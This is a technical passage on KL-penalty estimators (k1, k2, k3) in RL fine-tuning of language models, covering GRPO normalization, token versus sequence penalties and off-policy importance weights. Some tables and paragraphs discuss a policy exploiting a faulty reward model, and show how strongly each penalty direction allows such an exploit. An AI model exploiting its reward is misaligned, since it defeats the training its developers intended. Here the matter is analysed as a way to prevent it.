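The average gradient stays the same, but a good choice of v makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The corresponding loss term is the bracket multiplied by log π, with a stop-gradient on the bracket.

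Tang and Munos call the true KL a near-optimal baseline. Since it is unknown during training, they suggest a leave-one-out baseline, which for each sample is the average log-ratio of the other samples in the batch. Including the sample itself in the average would bias the gradient, multiplying its expected value by (n − 1)/n for a batch of n samples. With four samples, the penalty would be 25 percent too weak, the same as if β were 25 percent lower.

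A baseline helps most when the average log-ratio is large compared with its spread, as it often is for whole responses. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, where the distributions are close at every position, the log-ratio has a mean of 4.08 and a standard deviation of 2.87. If we treat the response as a single choice, subtracting 4.08 reduces the variance of each logit's gradient from 6.2 to 2.0.

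For single tokens, the true KL can be a bad baseline. The best constant is an average of the log-ratios, weighted by the squared length of each token's score. When one token dominates, its score is short, so most of the weight falls on the rarer tokens. The next table shows this for the earlier example, in which the policy gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Variances are summed over the three logits.

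| Baseline | Value | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.165 |
| True KL | 0.259 | 0.256 |
| Best constant | −0.412 | 0.110 |

Subtracting the KL as a baseline makes the gradient more than 50 percent noisier than using no baseline. Language models are often nearly certain of the next token, so an implementer should measure the effect of a per-token baseline before relying on it.

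### When the code rescales the reward

Putting k1 in the reward is equivalent to putting k2 in the loss when the raw reward is used. In practice, code usually processes the reward first. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the penalty is already in the reward, both operations apply to it too.

Subtracting the average is harmless and even gives the penalty a baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation can inflate the penalty. Suppose that all the responses in a group are correct and have the same reward. They then differ only in the penalty, so the standard deviation is proportional to β and the division cancels β. For four correct responses with log-ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the normalized rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether β is 0.001 or 0.1. On that prompt, the penalty is as strong as the reward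 would be on a prompt with mixed results. Only the small constant that many implementations add to the denominator prevents this, and only when β is small enough for that constant to dominate.

Liu and colleagues recommend combining the reward and the penalty before any normalization, because this preserves the trade-off that β sets. This holds within a group whose rewards differ, since normalization then divides both terms by the same number. It doesn't help when the rewards are all the same, because there is no reward signal to trade off against the penalty.

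*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* recommends the opposite order, normalizing the reward first and adding the KL term afterwards. For rewards of 0 or 1, it shows that GRPO's normalization changes the objective for each prompt from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, which puts more weight on prompts with very high or very low success rates. The paper keeps the penalty out of the reward because including it would change the average and standard deviation that define this objective.

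For GRPO, adding the penalty after normalization is safer, because its strength then depends on β for every prompt. The balance between reward and penalty still varies across prompts, however. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 percent and 0.22 at 5 percent, so dividing by it makes the reward gradient more than twice as strong relative to the penalty on the harder prompt. The same is true of k2 in loss. These results support DeepSeekMath's decision to keep the penalty out of the group calculation, but not its choice of k3.

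### Gradient experiments with 100 choices

Tang and Munos also compared each estimated gradient with the exact one, using the same kind of distributions over 100 options as before.

As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct gradient kept falling, while the errors of k1 in loss and k3 in loss leveled off because of their bias. The leave-one-out baseline reduced the gradient's variance only slightly. The log-ratio had a mean near 0.5 and a variance near 1, so even the exact KL as a baseline would remove only about a fifth of the gradient's variance.

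Tang and Munos then used the gradients to minimize the KL alone, starting from a policy far from the reference and taking four samples per step. The correct gradient reduced the KL, and k3 in loss reduced it more slowly. The KL rose with k1 in loss, which they attribute to random drift. A gradient that averages to zero is therefore worse than no penalty, because its noise still moves the parameters.

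The last experiment added a random reward for each option and started the policy at the reference. Tang and Munos measured the distance from the policy to the exact solution of the penalized problem. With the correct gradient, the policy moved toward that solution and got closer with 16 or 64 samples per step than with 4. With k1 or k3 in the loss, it did not get closer. More samples did not help with k3 because the policy was approaching the solution to a different problem.

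### A different optimum

With the forward KL as the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ is now a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tang and Munos confirmed that k3 in loss brings the policy to this solution and not to the exponential one that is optimal under the reverse KL.

The two solutions can be very different. The table compares them for two prompts with β = 0.1, where each prompt has two possible outputs, with rewards 1 and 0.

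| Output | Reference | Reverse KL optimum | Forward KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer (reward 0) | 50% | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| An exploit of the reward (reward 1) | 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90% |

On the first prompt, the forward KL keeps the policy closer to the reference, and wrong answers remain about a thousand times as common as under the reverse KL. At the forward KL optimum, r is at most 1 + (reward range)/β, which is 11 here, so extreme tail samples do not occur. At the reverse KL optimum, r reaches about 11,000.

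On the second prompt, the policy uses the exploit 2.2 percent of the time with the reverse KL penalty and 90 percent of the time with the forward KL penalty. The forward KL penalizes the policy for taking probability away from other outputs, but adds almost no penalty for the exploit itself. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer under the reference, the reverse KL optimum would use it about 0.002 percent of the time, while the forward KL optimum would still use it 90 percent of the time.

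The same β thus has a different effect under the two penalties, so a coefficient tuned with k3 in the loss will not generally work well with k1 in the reward.

### Bug or design choice?

Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss "a *bug* rather than a design". People who use it say they are penalizing the reverse KL, but the regularization they get is a side effect of a term meant to reduce noise.

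*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats the direction of the KL as one of several choices and derives correct losses for both directions. It also shows that k3 is exactly an "unnormalized" KL, a version for weights that need not sum to 1, which adds the total weight under the reference and subtracts the total under the policy. For ordinary probabilities, the two totals cancel, leaving the usual KL. However, the gradient of k3 on fixed samples is still not the gradient of the reverse KL.

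That paper also doesn't support using GRPO's code unchanged. Its slides say that GRPO's penalty omits an importance weight needed for samples from an older policy. If the code differentiates this weight, the weight has the same effect as ρ in K3++ even when the samples come from the current policy, because its value is then 1 but its derivative is the score.

Zhang and Ba also treat the forward KL as a legitimate penalty, and it did better than the plain reverse KL in their search experiments. They define an estimator for it, K5, whose value and gradient both match those of the forward KL on average. On each sample, K5 has the same gradient as k3 in loss, (1 − r) · ∇log π, and differs only in the reported value.

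Both sides therefore agree on what k3 in loss does but disagree about whether it is desirable, which depends on the purpose of the penalty. The reverse KL is much better for stopping a policy from exploiting its reward model with outputs that the reference almost never produces, as the 2.2 and 90 percent above show. There is a good case for using the forward KL to preserve what the reference can already do, because it penalizes the policy for dropping the reference's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlates closely with the forward KL, which supports this use but does not show that penalizing the forward KL would prevent forgetting.

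DeepSeekMath justifies k3 as an unbiased estimate, but unbiasedness is irrelevant to either purpose once the estimate is in the loss. An implementer who chooses the forward KL should also log it, for example with K5. In the tail example, k3 averages 0.0997, while the forward KL, which the gradient is reducing, is 0.367.

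## Penalizing each token or the whole response

The gradients in the previous section were for a single sampled token. In a full response, each token also affects the KL at later positions because it becomes part of their prefixes. A token-level loss omits this effect even when its gradient at every position is correct.

### The gradient for a whole response

Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the token at position t, and let gₜ be its score. Both add up over a response of T tokens. If we treat the response as one large choice, the result for k1 in the reward gives

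∇KL = average of (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Multiplying this out gives T² products of the form ℓₛ · gₜ. What each contributes depends on the order of the two positions:

- If s comes before t, the product averages to zero. Given the text before position t, ℓₛ is a known number, and gₜ averages to zero over the tokens that could come next.
- If s equals t, the average is the gradient of the next-token KL at that position.
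- If s comes after t, the product measures how token t affects the later divergence, and its average is generally not zero.

Dropping the terms that average to zero leaves

∇KL = average of Σₜ gₜ · (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T).

The estimate that Tang and Munos call cumulative multiplies each token's score, gₜ, by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A token-level penalty keeps only the term with the token's own log-ratio, gₜ · ℓₜ.

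### A two-step example

Suppose the policy and the reference both assign probability 0.5 to each of two first tokens, a and b. Their next-token distributions are identical after a but have a KL of 1 after b.

The score for b's logit is 0.5 when the policy draws b and −0.5 when it draws a. The first token's log-ratio is always zero, and the second token's averages 1 after b and 0 after a. The sequence-level gradient on b's logit is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0.25. The token-level gradient at that step is zero because both models assign the same probabilities there.

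The sequence-level penalty thus makes b less likely, even though the policy chooses it as often as the reference does. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, give a formula for the target distribution this penalty creates. At each step, the penalty is equivalent to a token-level reverse KL toward an altered reference, in which each token's probability is multiplied by exp(−later KL) and rescaled. In this example, the altered reference gives b a probability of 0.27. If the policy then learns to match the reference after b, the later KL falls to zero and b's target probability returns to 0.5.

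When the KL is the only objective, both penalties therefore have the same solution. Adding a reward can make the difference permanent. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. After a, the reference always answers correctly, but after b it does so only 1 percent of the time. Both penalties lead to the same behavior after b, where the policy answers correctly 99.6 percent of the time at a cost of 4.56 nats. They differ in how often the policy chooses b:

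| | Token-level penalty | Sequence-level penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that start with b | 49% | 1% |
| Average reward | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sequence KL | 2.23 | 0.68 |
| Reward − β · KL | 0.775 | 0.932 |

The token-level penalty leads to more than three times the KL of the response-level penalty, for slightly less reward, because the first choice is made without counting the 4.56 nats that follow b. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Yifan Zhang, 2026) gives a general condition for penalties that keep a policy close to its sampler. The token-level solutions multiply into the response-level solution only if their normalizing constants accumulate to the same total along every response.

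### Which level the code uses

The same estimator can give a sequence-level or a token-level penalty, depending on how the code applies it. Putting k1 in the reward gives a sequence-level penalty if each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens, as in PPO without discounting. The penalty is token-level if the code instead adds each token's log-ratio to that token's advantage after computing the returns.

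Similarly, k2 in the loss is token-level if the code squares each log-ratio and then adds up the results. If the code adds up the log-ratios first and then squares the total, it produces the full sequence-level gradient. k1 in the reward is therefore equivalent to k2 in the loss only if both treat each token, or both treat the whole response, as a single choice. The repaired versions of k3 are also token-level when the code applies them to each token.

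### Summing k3 over tokens

For one token, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL. One might expect the sum over a response to give the gradient of the sequence-level forward KL, but it does not. Its average gradient is

average over prefixes from π of Σₜ ∇KL(π_ref(· | prefix) ‖ π(· | prefix)).

Tang and Munos, and also Shah and colleagues, point out that using k3 in the loss combines forward KLs with prefixes sampled from the policy. The sequence-level forward KL would instead average over prefixes sampled from the reference, so the result is not the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

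The difference is largest where the policy rarely produces something the reference often produces. If the reference starts half of its responses with b and the policy starts only 1 percent that way, the sequence-level forward KL gives the text after b a weight of 0.5, while summed k3 gives it 0.01. Summed k3 still pushes the policy to choose b more often, but it does little to preserve what the model would write after b, which weakens the case for using k3 to preserve old abilities.

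Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, treat this combination as a legitimate option. Sequence-level reverse KL needs text sampled from the policy, and sequence-level forward KL needs text sampled from the reference. With a token-level loss, an implementer can choose the KL direction and the source of the text separately.

### Noise and response length

The sequence-level gradient is noisier because each token's score is multiplied by many log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive worst-case bounds on the variance in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. For a response of T tokens, the bounds grow with T² for the token-level estimate and T⁴ for the sequence-level one. They assume all the terms add up in the same direction, so the variance typically grows more slowly.

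The earlier example of a long response with independent tokens (0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4 at every position) shows more typical behavior. Suppose one pair of logits controls all the positions. No token affects the KL at later positions, so the forms below all have the same average gradient and differ only in noise. The table gives the gradient's standard deviation for one response as a multiple of that average.

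| Form of the gradient | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| Whole response, minus the true KL | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cumulative | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Cumulative, minus the expected remaining KL | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Token-level | 0.007 | 0.002 |

This example favors the token-level form because the choice of token doesn't affect later KL. In real text, that effect can be large even when the models are close at each token. Suppose 1,000 tokens remain, with an average KL of 0.01 each, and one choice of token leads to 10 percent more remaining KL than another. That difference is 1 nat, about seven times the typical log-ratio of a single token. But the remaining log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, so measuring the difference to within half a nat takes about 160 continuations of each choice. A few responses per prompt are therefore not enough to measure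 well the effect that the token-level penalty omits.

### Baselines and discounting

Tang and Munos subtract the leave-one-out baseline from each response's total log-ratio and multiply the result by the score of the whole response. This reduces noise from the overall size of the KL, while the cumulative form removes noise from earlier tokens.

Combining the two is harder because a good baseline for the cumulative form must predict the remaining KL from each prefix, and other responses have different prefixes. Tang and Munos say that useful token-level baselines are difficult to compute. PPO's value function can serve as one, since it learns to predict the remaining reward, including any penalty in it. If the code has exact next-token KLs, using them for the later positions also reduces the noise.

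Fu and colleagues interpolate between the two levels by multiplying the log-ratio k tokens later by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the token-level estimate, and γ = 1 gives the cumulative one. In the two-step example, γ = 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.125 on b's logit.

If the KL penalty is part of the reward, PPO's discount factor γ also determines how much the penalty on later tokens counts. With γ = 0.99, a log-ratio 100 tokens later counts for 37 percent of its value, and one 1,000 tokens later counts for almost nothing.

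### Dividing by response length

Training code often divides the summed penalty by a number of tokens, and the choice of divisor affects which tokens count most. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both with a KL of 0.02 nats per token, so their totals are 2 and 20 nats.

| Convention | Logged value | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response |
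|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, divided by the number of responses | 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each response divided by its own length | 0.02 | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| Sum, divided by all tokens in the batch | 0.02 | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |

Only the first convention estimates the sequence KL. The second, which *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* uses in its distillation objective, makes the penalty on each token ten times weaker in the long response. Changing β cannot undo this, because the factor differs between responses. The third, which Shah and colleagues use, weights all tokens in a batch equally, but the penalty per response weakens relative to the sum as average length grows. If the code divides the reward term by the same number, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same.

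In a token-level loss, these divisors only change the weights. If the penalty is in the reward, they also affect the policy's incentive to write shorter or longer responses. An undivided penalty favors shorter responses, because each extra token adds to the expected KL. Dividing by the response's own length favors padding. For example, padding the short response with 100 tokens on which the models agree halves its penalty from 0.02 to 0.01.

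### The case for each level

The main argument for the sequence-level penalty is that it matches the stated objective. Shah and colleagues take the sequence KL as the intended penalty and argue that following another gradient leads to a different optimum, as in the reward example above. They also warn that an update may be unstable near its solution if it is not the gradient of any function.

A token-level penalty generally produces such an update. In the two-step example, the first-step logits affect the size of the second-step update because they determine how often the policy reaches b, but the second-step logits do not affect the first-step update. If the update were the gradient of a function, these influences would be equal. This alone does not make training unstable. If every prefix had its own logits, the token-level penalty would still have a well-defined solution at each position,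 found by working backward from the last token. A real network shares parameters across positions, so it has no such guarantee.

Zhang and Ba argue for token-level penalties in reasoning and agent training, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. A sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it in the response. Zhang and Ba accept that the sequence-level penalty may seem more correct for the stated objective, but conclude that it does not help in these settings. Reliable rewards strengthen their argument because they reduce the need to keep whole responses within the range that a reward model can score accurately.

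Strauss and colleagues give a theoretical reason to avoid the sequence-level KL in distillation. They consider a student that must choose correctly L times in a row, with a teacher that almost always does so. After a wrong first choice, the teacher chooses at random, as the untrained student always does. The KL over the remaining choices is therefore zero after a wrong first choice, but grows with L² after a correct one. The first sequence-level update moves nearly all the student's probability to the wrong first choice, and recovering takes a number of updates exponential in L². Token-level training needs only about L log L updates.

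This result does not carry over directly to RLHF, where the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so all the later KLs start at zero and grow where the reward changes the policy. The sequence-level penalty then favors openings after which training has changed little, such as refusing or ending the response early. If training teaches the model to reason at length after a certain opening, the penalty on that opening includes the divergence of all the reasoning that follows.

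A sequence-level penalty discourages tokens that lead to divergence later in the response. This helps when the later divergence comes from exploiting a faulty reward model, but hurts when it is the skill that training is meant to teach. The case for the sequence-level penalty is therefore strongest in RLHF with a learned reward and fairly short responses, and the case for the token-level penalty is strongest in long reasoning tasks with reliable rewards. With a token-level penalty, however, β is no longer the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of sequence KL, and the exp(R/β) formula for the ideal policy no longer applies to whole responses.

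## Correcting for samples from another policy

The gradients in the last two sections assume that every sample comes from the current policy. In training, the text usually comes from a slightly different sampling policy, μ. The standard correction is to multiply each sample by an importance weight, w = π/μ. This works well for single tokens if the code differentiates the weight correctly, but it fails for whole responses.

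### How samples become off-policy

Samples most often come from another policy because training code uses one batch for several updates. Generating responses is slow, so the code typically generates a large batch, splits it into mini-batches and updates the policy after each one. Only the first update uses samples from the current policy.

Agent training adds delay. Zhang describes systems in which episodes last minutes and end at unpredictable times. The machines that generate text keep using the last checkpoint they received while another machine trains on responses as they arrive. The checkpoint's age therefore varies between responses, with no fixed limit.

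Two policies with identical parameters can also differ because of software. Most systems generate text with a fast inference engine and train with a different program, and differences in quantization and low-level arithmetic change the probabilities slightly. The gap can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because the two programs may choose different subnetworks for the same text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes recording the choice during generation and reusing it in training, and reports that this was crucial for stable training.

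Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, is a deliberate change to the sampling policy, like the temperature and top-p settings discussed earlier.

### How large the bias is

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier tail example. The reverse KL is 0.0997. If the samples come from μ = (0.99, 0.01), the second token appears ten times as often as it would under the policy, and k3 averages 0.949, almost ten times the true KL. On the same samples, k1 averages 0.057, a little over half the true KL.

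The error can also go the other way. If μ gives the second token a probability of only 0.0001, the average of k3 falls to 0.015.

The ranking reverses when all the distributions are close. In the earlier close pair, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 under the policy and 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference. If μ is (0.55, 0.45), the average of k3 is only 1.3 percent too low, but k1 averages 0.0001 instead of 0.0204. The positive and negative values of k1 nearly cancel even under the policy, so a small change in how often each occurs can remove what is left. If the probabilities differ by a small fraction ε, the error from sampling under μ is of order ε² for k1, the same order as the KL itself, and of order ε³ for k3. An unweighted k3 is therefore reasonable to log while the policies stay close, but tail samples make it fail.

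### Weighting the estimate

Multiplying by w cancels the sampling probability:

average over μ of w·k3 = Σ μ · (π/μ) · k3 = Σ π · k3 = KL(π‖π_ref).

The same step works for k1 or any other unbiased estimate. The next table shows the results for the tail example with four sampling policies, which differ in how often they produce the second token.

| Probability of the second token under μ | Mean of k3, unweighted | Mean of w·k3 | SD of w·k3 | SD of w·k1 |
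|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.0997 | 9.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 (same as π) | 0.0997 | 0.0997 | 2.98 | 0.149 |
| 0.01 | 0.949 | 0.0997 | 0.94 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 (same as π_ref) | 9.44 | 0.0997 | 0.28 | 0.049 |

The weighted estimate is more precise than the on-policy one when the sampling policy is wider than the current policy. When the sampling policy gives the tail sample a probability of 0.01, the standard deviation of w·k3 is 0.94, compared with 2.98 on-policy, because the tail sample appears ten times as often with a tenth of the weight. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the policy, so an older copy is often wider than the current one, and some staleness may help here. Sampling at a temperature below 1 narrows the sampling policy and makes the estimate less precise. The weighted k1 is much more precise than the weighted k3 in every row.

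The estimate is unbiased only under three conditions:

- μ gives some probability to everything that π or π_ref can produce.
- The code uses the probabilities that actually generated the samples.
- The code does not clip w.

Recomputing the sampling probabilities with the training software violates the second condition. The weight then corrects for staleness but not for the mismatch between the sampling and training software. On the first update after sampling, the weight equals 1 for every token, even though the samples came from a slightly different distribution.

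Clipping w the way PPO already clips the same ratio, usually to a range like 0.8 to 1.2, can leave most of the bias in place. In the tail example, with μ = (0.99, 0.01), the second token has w = 0.1. Raising that to 0.8 gives w·k3 an average of 0.760.

A limit on the ratio also acts mainly on the wrong tokens. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, although its probability has changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The common token's probability has changed by 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still inside PPO's usual range.

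Code that sums over the full vocabulary needs no weight for the next token, because the exact next-token KL does not depend on which token μ produced.

### Truncated sampling

Weights cannot correct for tokens that μ never produces. In the earlier example with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", top-p sampling might remove "maybe", which has probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference. The two remaining tokens each get a weight of 0.99. Weighting changes the average of k3 only from 0.100 to 0.099, while the true KL is 0.259.

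Sampling at a different temperature is easier to correct for because every token keeps a nonzero probability. The importance weights are exact as long as the recorded probabilities were computed with the temperature applied.

To correct for truncation, *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes storing the set of tokens kept at each step and applying the same mask to the current policy, so that both policies choose from the same tokens. This makes the ratio π/μ valid again for the reward term. The KL term also requires masking the reference, which changes the quantity being estimated. With "maybe" masked out of both the policy and the reference, the KL is 0.079. The masked penalty omits the token on which the two differ most, so it is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

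### Differentiating the weight

The weight depends on the policy's parameters, so code can either differentiate it or put it under a stop-gradient. Both choices give the same logged value but different penalties. If the code differentiates everything, the earlier calculation for K3++ applies with every term multiplied by w, which gives

∇(w·k3) = −w · log r · ∇log π.

The average of this over μ is the gradient of the reverse KL. If w is under a stop-gradient, only the weighted derivative of k3 remains, w · (1 − r) · ∇log π. Its average over μ is the gradient of the forward KL, even though w corrects for sampling from μ.

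The right treatment depends on the estimator. The table gives the average derivative with respect to the first token's logit in the tail example, for samples from μ = (0.99, 0.01). The correct value is 0.0047.

| Loss term | No weight | Weight under stop-gradient | Weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.0090 | 0 | **0.0047** |
| k2 | 0.0461 | **0.0047** | −0.0059 |
| k3 | 0.989 | 0.0990 | **0.0047** |

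GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss without an importance weight, which makes the penalty gradient 210 times too strong here. Most of the error comes from using the forward KL, and omitting the weight multiplies the error by ten.

k2 needs the stop-gradient. Its derivative already gives the right multiplier, so differentiating the weight as well adds the gradient of k2's bias, which is large enough in this example to reverse the sign. A code change from k3 to k2 therefore has to change how the code treats w.

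When samples come from another policy μ, the gradient of unweighted k1 no longer averages to zero. Minimizing k1 lowers the log-probability of those samples, which pushes the trained policy away from μ regardless of the reference policy.

The three correct entries use the same expression for each sample, except that k1's gradient has an extra term that averages to zero. For k2 and k3, the single-sample gradient has a standard deviation of 0.046, about a third of the 0.145 measured on-policy. The wider sampling policy therefore reduces noise in the gradient as well as in the value.

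### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

The best-known use of the weighted estimator is in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, whose developers trained the model with GRPO and replaced its KL term, for each token, with

(π/π_old) · (π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1).

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, so this is w·k3. The report describes the gradient of the new term as unbiased, which is true for the next-token reverse KL if the code differentiates the ratio, as the formula implies. The change therefore not only accounted for old samples but also turned GRPO's forward KL penalty into a reverse one, even on the first mini-batch, where the current policy and π_old are the same apart from software differences.

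The change is meant to address a problem with tokens that are far less likely under the current policy than under the reference. The gradient of plain k3 multiplies their scores by 1 − r, whose magnitude grows without bound as π shrinks. According to the report, the resulting noisy updates build up, degrade the quality of later samples and make training unstable.

The corrected multiplier is (π/μ) · log(π/π_ref). For a token already in the batch, it goes to zero as π does, because π shrinks faster than its logarithm grows. When the multiplier is negative, which raises the token's probability, its size is at most π_ref/(e·μ). For the second token in the tail example, that limit is 3.7 and the multiplier is −0.46, compared with −99 for plain k3.

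Applying a stop-gradient to the weight would also prevent the unlimited growth, because the multiplier would be (π − π_ref)/μ, which is −9.9 here. Stability is therefore a reason to include the weight, but it is not enough to decide whether to differentiate it.

According to the report, the correction removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably, but its account of the method doesn't compare runs with and without the correction. The developers also used several other stabilizing measures, including the routing and masking described above, so the model's success is weak evidence that the correction helps. They found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

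Another of these measures removes the reward term for an old response if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. The published formula does not mask the KL term, so the penalty still applies to those responses.

### Weights for each kind of penalty

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identified the missing weight in GRPO and proposed the same w·k3 as the fix. Its main derivations, called Regularized Policy Gradient, cover the simpler case where the sampling policy is also the reference. The next table gives the loss terms for the ordinary and unnormalized KL, and the factor that multiplies the score in each gradient.

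| Penalty, with μ as the reference | Loss term | Multiplier of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log π | −1 |
| Forward KL, unnormalized | w − log w − 1 | w − 1 |
| Reverse KL | w·log w | w·(log w + 1) |
| Reverse KL, unnormalized | w·log w − w | w·log w |

For ordinary probability distributions, the two versions of each penalty have the same average gradient, because their multipliers differ only by w, and w times the score averages to zero over μ. But when the policy still equals μ, the unnormalized multipliers are zero on every sample, while the normalized ones are −1 and 1 and add only noise. The unnormalized forms are therefore better early in each batch.

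An implementer can either differentiate the loss term or apply a stop-gradient to the multiplier and multiply the result by log π. Detaching w inside the loss term mixes the two methods and gives a different gradient, as happens with w·k3.

With a separate reference, the multiplier becomes w·log(π/π_ref) for the reverse KL and w − π_ref/μ for the forward KL. Differentiating w·k3 with a stop-gradient on w gives the forward-KL multiplier, so this version is a sound way to penalize the forward KL and is a mistake only if the intended penalty is the reverse KL.

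Using the sampling policy as the reference also saves memory. The code can store the sampling policy's log-probabilities during generation, so only the current policy has to be in memory during training.

Liu and colleagues derive the same correction by considering where the penalty is placed. A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage, which PPO already multiplies by π/μ. A penalty in the loss is not multiplied by this ratio, and Liu and colleagues say that implementations have always omitted the ratio there. They propose finding the multiplier that the loss term produces on-policy, holding it constant, and treating it like an advantage, with both the ratio and PPO's clipping applied. For k2, this multiplier is log(π/π_ref).

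PPO's clipping affects the gradient in fewer cases than limiting w directly, because it stops the gradient only once the ratio has moved past the limit in the direction the penalty pushes it. In the tail example, the second token's ratio is 0.1 and the penalty pushes it up, so the clip has no effect and the gradient stays correct.

A penalty in the reward avoids the problem if the code recomputes the log-ratio at each update. PPO code often computes it once instead, when it samples the batch, and keeps it fixed for all the updates. The penalty is then KL(π‖π_ref) minus KL(π‖μ), as with the PPO libraries discussed earlier. In the tail example, its gradient is 0.0024, about half the correct value.

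### What token-level weights leave out

A token-level weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it. The weighted sum over a response estimates

average over responses from μ of Σₜ KL(π(· | prefix) ‖ π_ref(· | prefix)),

with prefixes from μ instead of π.

In the earlier two-token response, the next-token KL at the second step was 0.1 after "yes", 0.4 after "no" and 1.0 after "maybe", and the sequence KL was 0.425. Suppose μ produces these first tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, compared with 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 under the policy. The weights give the right value of 0.259 for the first step, but the second step averages 0.250 instead of 0.166. The total is 0.509, about 20 percent too high.

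This is an ordinary bias in a logged sequence KL, but it may matter less for a token-level penalty, because the gradient at each prefix is still that of the reverse KL at that prefix, and μ only determines how heavily each prefix is weighted. The problem is worse for a sequence-level penalty, because the token-level weights also omit each token's effect on the later KL.

Correcting the prefixes requires multiplying the ratios of all the tokens up to the current one. For the reward, which depends on the whole response, the exact weight is the product over every token. Yao and colleagues describe the usual token-level objective in PPO and GRPO as a first-order approximation to this product. When every ratio wₜ is close to 1,

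w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T ≈ 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (w_T − 1).

The omitted terms involve pairs of tokens and larger groups, and a response of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs. If every ratio is 1.001, the exact product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. If every ratio is 1.005, the values are 147 and 6. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but small changes at every token can still produce a large error over a long response. The approximate gradient is exact when the policy equals μ and loses accuracy as the policy moves away during a batch, which is the basic reason to limit that movement.

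### Why whole-response weights are impractical

The exact product removes the bias at a very high cost in noise. If the tokens are independent and each has a chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖μ) of 0.01, the average of the squared weight over T tokens is 1.01ᵀ:

| Tokens | Average squared weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |

A per-token χ² of 0.01 is small, equivalent to a KL of about 0.005 nats. Yet for responses of 1,000 tokens, by a common rule of thumb, 21,000 weighted responses are only as useful as one on-policy response. A typical response has a weight of about 0.007, and the weights average 1 only because rare responses have very large ones. A batch of ordinary size would contain none of these, so the weighted estimate would usually be far too low.

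Software mismatch alone can cause this. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.02 per token, χ² per token is about 0.0004, and the average squared weight after 10,000 tokens is 55.

Weighting each position only by the probability ratios of the tokens up to that point is also unbiased, and it is less noisy because the weights for early tokens multiply few ratios. At 1,000 tokens with a per-token χ² of 0.01, the squared weight averaged over positions is about 2,100, which is a tenth of the whole-response figure but still too large to be useful. Implementers therefore have to use token-level weights and keep μ close enough to π that the remaining bias is small.

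### Keeping the right optimum without weights

A training method can end at the right policy even if its updates are biased. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) examines which off-policy updates leave the optimal policy unchanged once training reaches it. The paper considers updates that multiply the score of a whole response by a weight and an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

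Without a KL penalty, the weight at the optimum must provably be proportional to the whole-response importance weight wherever the advantage is nonzero. With a KL penalty in the reward, another option needs no weights but requires the baseline to equal the optimal value of the penalized objective for that prompt.

This works because the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), so the penalized reward R − β·log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. At the optimum, the penalized reward is 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 for a correct answer and 0 + 0.931 = 0.931 for a wrong one. The group average is therefore 0.931 whatever mixture of answers μ produces, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

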